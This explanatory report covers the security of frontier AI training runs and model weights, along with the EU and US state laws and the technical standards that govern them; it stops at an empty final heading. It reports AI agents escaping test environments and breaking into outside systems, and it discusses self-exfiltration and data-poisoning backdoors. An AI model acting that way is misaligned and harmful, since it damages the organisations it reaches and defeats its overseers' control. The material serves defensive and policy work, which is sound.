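# Security duties for frontier AI training infrastructure and open-weight models

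## What must be protected in a frontier training run, and from what?

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a cluster of specialised chips runs the model over an enormous body of text, predicting each next piece and adjusting the weights to reduce errors. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, are expensive to train. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

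Laws and technical standards now call for developers to protect both model weights and the training infrastructure (the chips, servers, networks, buildings, software and data) that produces them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a few train on machines with many different owners. Whether these developers can meet the same duties depends on what a training run contains and what threats it faces.

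### One run, from data to release

Frontier companies publish little about how they train, so the clearest view comes from a smaller public project, Apertus. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built this language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is somewhat below the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law starts to presume that a model belongs to the most capable class. Apertus was not a frontier model, but it went through the same main stages, which *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes from the operator's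 side.

The team first gathered its data, downloading most of it from established archives, and filtered out toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. A program then converted the text into tokens, about 63 terabytes stored in some 2,800 large files. The team kept these files on a file system shared with other CSCS users, then moved them to faster solid-state storage because reading speeds were uneven. The code was a modified copy of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, together with launch scripts and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). CSCS let the researchers bring their own containers and did not maintain a central set.

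Pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, took about three months for the larger version. It used more than 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips that do the training. During this stage, the current weights are in the GPUs' working memory. The team split the model across GPUs and trained several copies in parallel on different data, and the GPUs constantly exchanged results over the cluster's internal network.

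A crash erases working memory, so every long training run saves checkpoints. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) and the seeds of the random number generators, according to *MoFa* (2025). A checkpoint from late in the run is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. The Apertus scripts wrote a checkpoint shortly before each block of time on the shared machine ran out. Copies accumulate quickly. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on the Aurora supercomputer that kept two restart checkpoints, so that one was always valid, and also saved the weights alone every 1,000 steps. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 523 checkpoint events in 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster, where the data travelled from GPU memory over a storage network to a shared file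 server.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The Apertus team trained the model first on example conversations and then on preferences between possible answers. CSCS ran most evaluations on a second partition with older GPUs, so the weights had to be readable from there too.

The last step was release, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists what the team published: the final models in two sizes, intermediate checkpoints, data preparation scripts, training code and evaluation suites. A company that keeps its weights releases a model by moving the weights to servers that answer customers' requests, without giving customers the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an earlier stage in which the company's own employees use the model for practical work. Even closed weights therefore leave the training cluster,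 and the developer has to guard them in more than one place.

### What is worth protecting

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure. They differ a good deal in what a thief would gain and in how well a developer can guard them.

Weights matter most because stealing them spares a rival the data, chips, methods and money needed to reproduce them. RAND points out that a rival with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. Weights are also compact. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of Apertus take up 140 gigabytes, which is about 1/450 the size of the tokenised data and fits on a pocket drive. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND considers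 a modest advantage for the defender because a transfer of that size is easier to notice.

Weights also give their holder a head start on the next model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that the logged stages of further pre-training used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 5 gigawatt-hours for training the first version from scratch.

Algorithmic know-how is harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find it scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They count 44 ways an attacker could obtain it. Their main recommendation is to limit how many people and systems hold a complete insight.

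For training data, integrity often matters more than secrecy. Developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival can do the same. But anyone who can write to the sources or the file store can influence what the model learns.

Compute is an asset apart from anything it produces, and hours lost to a fault or an intruder cannot be recovered. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, has 10,752 GPUs of the type that trained Apertus, and other scientists were waiting to use them.

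### Five kinds of harm

Most security rules are meant to prevent the theft of model weights. An employee who copies a late checkpoint to a private drive has taken the model, and the developer cannot get every copy back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are built into the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

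It is hard to tell how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model of its time leaking irreversibly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and there are probably more cases that outsiders don't know about. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, since copying leaves the original in place and companies have little reason to announce a theft.

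Tampering changes what a model does without stealing its weights. For example, an attacker might plant web pages that teach a coding model to write an insecure login routine whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The model would behave normally in any test that lacked the phrase. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes this technique, in which malicious samples in the training data (data poisoning) create a hidden behaviour (a backdoor) that only a particular trigger sets off. The Apertus team put some synthetic text into its own pre-training data so that researchers could study poisoning. An insider with write access to the code, the containers or a checkpoint could tamper with the model without planting anything on the web.

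Someone with harmful aims might also want the cluster rather than the developer's model. A customer could rent GPUs under a false name and train a system for breaking into company networks. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that such a customer could split the work among several cloud providers to stay below the amount of compute that would draw regulators' attention.

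A cluster's internet connection is itself a danger. During the Apertus project, crawlers inside CSCS visited websites on a large scale, partly to check which owners had opted out of AI training. Outside internet providers raised the alarm because the traffic looked like a denial-of-service attack, which floods its target with requests. The crawling was innocent, but a hostile user of the same machine could have used the same 400-gigabit-per-second connection for a real attack.

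Technical failures can disrupt a training run without any attacker. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so a single fault can stop all of them until the operators restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Checkpoints limit the work lost in a crash, but they also make theft easier because each one is another copy to protect.

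The newest concern is a model in training that acts outside its permitted environment. In pre-training, a model only predicts text. Later, developers let it run programs and use tools to practise long tasks, and it may then find a route from its test machine to the open internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents left their permitted environment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The extreme case is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

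### Security of the infrastructure and safety of the model

People in this field use "safety" and "security" loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. Its example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental errors, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum. Stopping the attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, a routine that catches accidentally corrupted files in a training run may not catch deliberate corruption.

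A slightly different distinction is more useful for describing developers' duties. Infrastructure security concerns who can reach or change the model, and model safety concerns what the model does when people use it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes roughly this distinction. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter treats training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs as safety measures, and access controls, encryption and restricted entry to data centres as security measures.

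By Lin and colleagues' test, self-exfiltration is mainly a safety problem, because it need not involve a human attacker. The Code instead lists it as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees. The Code's classification seems more useful in practice, because many of the barriers that would stop a human insider would also stop a model.

Either kind of protection can fail while the other holds. A model that is well secured against theft may still explain how to make a poison to anyone who asks through the official interface. Another may refuse every such request but be stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief can steal it and train the refusals away. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a version of this second case, in which a company defends its public product well but leaves its training infrastructure and stored weights comparatively exposed.

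### Open weights and scattered machines

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and data are public. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of such models often reveal little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. An open-source model is an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it freely. Definitions differ on how much of the code and data the developer must also publish. Apertus is among the more open models, with a permissive licence, its training code and scripts for rebuilding the data set.

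The words "distributed" and "decentralised" describe the machines used for training. In older technical usage, distributed training meant training on more than one GPU, which today covers every large run. Kryś and colleagues propose to reserve "distributed" for training across several distant sites under one coordinator, and to use "decentralised" for training on machines supplied by a community, with no central coordinator. They concede that no project had fully eliminated central coordination by 2025. It is therefore more workable to define decentralised training by ownership, as training on machines controlled by many independent owners.

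How a developer trains a model does not determine whether it publishes the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, and neither company published the weights. Apertus was trained at a single supercomputing centre, and anyone can download its weights. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, is also open-weight, but many contributors trained it on machines on different continents.

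Decentralised training can even be designed to keep a model closed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a system in which each participant holds only one part of the network and none ever has the full set of weights. At regular intervals, the system applies random, reversible transformations at the boundaries between the parts. The network still computes the same results, but parts saved at different times no longer fit together.

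Security rules meant to keep weights from leaving a developer's control conflict with the plans of open-weight developers, who intend to publish them. RAND observes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no further value. But this conflict applies only to theft. Poisoned data, a misused cluster, a failed GPU or a model that escapes onto the network can harm developers who publish their weights as much as those who don't. A backdoor is arguably worse in published weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

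## What do the laws in force require of developers?

Four statutes now deal directly with the security of frontier models: the EU's AI Act and state acts in California, New York and Illinois. As of December 2026, only the AI Act and the California act are in force. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, although the main duties in the Illinois act start a year later. The AI Act requires developers to protect their most capable models, while the state acts require them to publish how they protect the weights and to do what they published.

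### "Adequate" cybersecurity in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of systemic-risk models, its class for the most capable models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under point (d), they must also ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models that were on the market earlier.

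The article does not define "adequate". Most of the detail comes from recital 115, and recitals help interpret an EU law but do not create duties. Under the recital, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass safety measures. The suggested measures are security policies, established technical solutions, and controls on computer access and entry to buildings. The level of protection depends on the circumstances and the risk, so measures that are adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

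The duty covers the data centre as well as the weights. A developer that rents its cluster still has the duty, and would presumably have to secure the owner's cooperation by contract. The recital also refers to protection along the entire model lifecycle, "if appropriate". Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. It includes any later development by the same provider, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). On that reading, a checkpoint from the second month of training also needs protection.

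The recital omits some threats to a training run, including hardware faults and customers who rent the cluster to train something dangerous.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Because "adequate" is a loose standard, a developer cannot easily tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The Code of Practice reduces that uncertainty. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Article 55 contains a matching rule for systemic-risk models.

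Developers who sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to write a framework describing how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission expects them to confirm the framework within four weeks of reporting a new systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The chapter also lists specific security measures. Signatories are generally expected to match the state of the art, though small companies have simpler ways to comply.

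*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must make its own case that it meets them.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand evaluations of a model, order corrective measures, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission began with such requests. By late August, it had sent them to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in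 *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

### Why an open licence does not remove the duty

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, if their weights and information on their architecture and use are public.

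That exemption does not cover the security duty, which is in Article 55. It applies only to the documentation duties in Article 53, and its last sentence excludes systemic-risk models altogether. Recital 104 explains that an open licence and a transparent model are not sufficient grounds for excusing a provider whose model presents systemic risk. This makes sense for most of the harms at issue. Publishing a model reduces the need for documentation, because outsiders can inspect the model, but it does not make the model less dangerous if someone misuses it.

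Training Apertus took about 60% of the compute at the EU threshold, so its developers qualify for the exemption and have no duty under Article 55. If they trained a successor with twice the compute, they would lose the exemption and acquire the security duty, even under the same licence. The Code would then offer them relief only if a more capable model's weights were already public.

### One clause in three state laws

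California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

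All three acts require a "large frontier developer" to publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. The seventh, worded the same in each act, is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by internal or external parties. The only notable difference is in the introduction to the list, where the bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

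The clause is narrower than the European duty because it covers weights but not the data, algorithms and servers that recital 115 mentions. None of the acts defines "unreleased", but the ordinary meaning would include checkpoints, a finished model awaiting launch and a closed model whose weights never leave the company's servers. "Transfer" covers theft. "Modification" covers an insider who alters a stored checkpoint, but less clearly covers someone who plants poisoned web pages, since that person never touches the weights.

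### Describing protection and providing it

None of the state acts sets a minimum level of security. A developer whose framework stated that any of its engineers could copy checkpoints to a laptop would still satisfy the clause, which only requires the developer to describe its practice. Another item on the list covers national and international standards, but it too only requires the developer to describe how it incorporates them.

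The description has legal force once it is public. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and lets the state penalise a developer that violates it. The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

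A company that promises more in its framework takes on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Readers may not be able to tell a vague framework from a detailed one, because developers can redact whatever they need to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

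Under all three acts, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied a frontier model without causing such harm would not trigger a report on that ground, so the reports will give little indication of how often weights are stolen.

Only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit should show whether a company follows its own framework, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework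 would stop a capable thief.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of security or framework duties | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
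| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not in the Act | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. New York originally planned maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut them to a tenth of those amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership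 statement on file, and the penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day.

### Which models and developers the laws cover

Both the EU and the states use training compute as a rough measure of how capable a model is. For pre-training, the rule of thumb already used for Apertus gives an estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The factor is six because each active weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

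Consider a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the EU threshold but about an eighth of the states' threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to ensure adequate cybersecurity under EU law but would have no duties under the three state acts. Reaching the states' threshold would take about 167 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or about 830 billion active parameters with the same data. The formula leaves out later stages of training, which also count toward the thresholds. The state acts expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

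In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. It is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. California's Department of Technology must also review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider the views of the open-source community.

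The states add a revenue test. A frontier developer is "large" only if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a very large technology company would count as large. The test is the same for open and closed models, so a company as big as Meta meets it either way.

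The test leaves out open projects run by start-ups, charities or volunteers with revenues below the threshold, even if they train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Projects that do would still be frontier developers, and would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But they would not have to publish a framework or describe how they secure their weights, and the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. New York separately exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California's legislators wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

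The acts are written for models trained by an identifiable developer, so they are harder to apply to decentralised projects. If 1,000 independent owners contributed equally to a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, each would supply only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could make the whole network a single frontier developer. California's act does not define the word. Even as one developer, the network would count as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million, and the acts do not specify whether the members' revenues would be combined. Owners who merely join the same run are not affiliates, since none controls the others.

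The EU has no revenue test, so a start-up or volunteer network that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have the full security duty. It would first have to determine who the provider is, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to guidelines with examples for collaborative development.

Under the EU guidelines, people who modify a published model become providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and their duties then cover only the modification. For the example model, a third would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the state threshold, which seems to exclude anyone who lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model.

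### Companies that rent out compute

None of the four laws requires companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are or what they are training. Under NIS2, a general EU cybersecurity directive, cloud and data-centre companies must keep their own services secure. In the United States, export controls may require a company to know something about its foreign customers.

Two earlier American measures went further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required operators of computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer renting enough compute to train such a model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work promptly. Developers would have had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training began, including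 against sophisticated attackers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the identity checks. It requires developers to describe their security measures, whereas the vetoed bill would have required them to protect their models. Its only provisions on clusters concern CalCompute, a proposed public cluster.

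Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, required developers training models above 10^26 FLOP to tell the government what they planned, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not completed the rule when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. No federal statute has replaced the order's reporting duties.

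Few laws specifically target customers who rent GPUs under a false name. Identity checks would help, but probably not enough on their own. In Kryś and colleagues' example, a customer splits a job among several cloud providers, which would defeat any check that looked only at one provider's share.

### Models that are still in testing

The largest open legal question in the EU is whether the security duty applies before a model reaches the market. The training cluster holds the unreleased weights during that period, so the answer determines how much of the duty concerns training.

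The text supports both sides on whether the Act covers the period before a model goes on the market. Articles 3(63) and 2(8) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before then, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. But the recital and the Code both refer to the entire lifecycle, and the Code expressly includes development before release. The European Commission's *Recital 114* also calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover that period.

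A model used only inside the company that developed it may still fall under the EU AI Act. A model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

One way to reconcile these texts is to apply the duty to any model that a developer eventually markets, and to assess at that point how it has protected the model since the start of pre-training. This would still not cover a model that never reaches the market, and the assessment would come too late to prevent a theft during training.

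Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. Claude used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

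In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Some lawyers objected that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

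The official's position has some basis in the text, because Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. But the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and a court might not extend the phrase to an accident. The position is also of limited use for protecting weights, because a checkpoint stolen from a training cluster and kept outside Europe might have no effect on the EU market for years.

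The companies replied on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both as early as December, though it may wait until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

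The American state laws largely avoid this dispute. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a sufficiently large model, and a large developer's framework must cover internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. But if a model escapes, nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, the developer has to report the escape only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

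## What do security standards ask of a training data centre?

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it, and the American state acts let developers describe whatever security measures they use. The concrete measures come from technical documents, most of which build on RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

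### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and searched published records of past attacks. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as guessing a password, tricking an employee or exploiting outdated software. Others take more effort, such as bribing an engineer, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, or working out a chip's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. The list also includes armed break-ins. Some of the tools are cheap, including a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Because RAND looked only at theft, the list leaves out data poisoning and other sabotage.

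The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminals, but higher for state attackers, so a company worried only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

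| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security: multifactor login, software updates, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded buildings, outside security reviews | Not specified |
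| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, copy-resistant software interfaces, constant testing by hired attackers | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, limits on output built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, tight limits on suppliers | 8 |

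Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Suppose an engineer wants to examine a checkpoint. At SL2, she logs in with a hardware security key and works on a server, and the system records what she does. A dishonest engineer could still copy the file, because SL2, as RAND defines it, isn't meant to stop insiders. At SL3, she can reach the weights only through a program that makes copying difficult. Sensitive requests need approval from more than one person, and staff and software monitor for unusual activity. At SL5, she works under supervision in a guarded room with no outside connection, and the rules prevent her from taking large amounts of data out.

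RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Developers would need equipment that did not exist, and probably help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a particular company meets. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office which attackers they aim to stop and how their measures will do so, but the public gets at most a summary. RAND's interviewees generally thought that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures. In 2023, companies began publishing voluntary safety frameworks in which they promise stronger security for more capable models, often by naming the attackers to be stopped. RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

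*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, finds that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It also says that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because the company judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies, puts the industry's current best practice below SL5. It predicts that AI will automate AI research before developers reach that level.

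OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the project's draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. Their participation does not commit either company to meeting the standard.

### What the Code's signatories agree to do

The *Code of Practice* (2025) requires each signatory to set a security goal specifying the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This minimum is close to SL3. The goal must also cover states only if the signatory expects them to attack, given what its models can do. Appendix 4 lists measures by objective. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

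The general measures are strong logins, email filters, rules on removable drives and regular software updates. They block common ways into a company's network, but they don't stop an attacker who is already inside.

The Code's first measure for unreleased weights is a registry of every device and location that holds a copy. Without one, a security team can lose track of copies, some of which end up on evaluation machines or backup servers with weaker protection. The Code pairs the registry with access controls and an alert whenever someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage, which should expose an employee who copies them to a private drive.

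Encryption protects copies of the weights in storage and in transit. The Code specifies at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a separate security chip, so a thief who steals a disk or taps a cable gets only unreadable data. Programs may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power is off, so that no readable temporary file stays on a disk after the job ends.

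Physical security rules allow only people who need access to enter data centres and other sensitive rooms, and require regular inspections for intruders and unknown devices. These rules are meant to stop someone from removing a drive or plugging in a malicious cable.

Attackers can also reach the weights through software that reads them. Signatories authorise only the programs and people that need access, and check the list at least every six months. These checks should ensure that a stolen account no longer gives access to the weights if its owner has changed teams. A security team also reviews each program with access, because a flaw in an evaluation script could leak the weights even if every user were honest. Output limits slow any remaining leak. Only a small number of people may bypass the restricted interfaces.

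Signatories guard against insider threats by running background checks on staff and contractors who might gain read or write access, and by training employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. The same part of the appendix covers isolated environments for models and checks of training data for tampering.

The last group of measures checks whether the others work. Hired attackers try to break into networks and buildings, members of the public can earn rewards for finding flaws in public-facing systems, and a response team watches for intrusions. Such tests can reveal rules that are written down but not followed. But the Code calls for independent outside reviews only when a signatory's own expertise is inadequate, which leaves the signatory to judge its own competence.

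### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption does not usually protect model weights while a chip is using them, because the chip must decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by processing the data inside a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read.

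The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its loaded software and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. The developer's own server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version, a step called attestation. If they match, the server can release the key that decrypts the weights. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from the relevant memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypts any results before it lifts the block. A developer that rents a cluster can therefore keep its weights from the cluster's administrators and from an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

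RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology unready for production. Current chips still fall short of SL5. The SL5 draft requires the AI chip to enforce its own isolation, so that a compromised server cannot switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues point to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation depends on a secure area in the server's main processor. Manufacturers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

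More subtly, an attacker could combine several approved operations into a sequence that copies the weights out. One remedy is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order, which researchers demonstrated in a 2024 prototype called Ascend-CC. Another is to merge the operations into larger blocks that the developer has checked for leaks. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either approach will work for all training and research jobs.

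Chip makers need years to design such features, so developers have to request them long before they buy. The *Code of Practice* calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", which presumably gives signatories some leeway while the hardware matures.

### Slowing the way out

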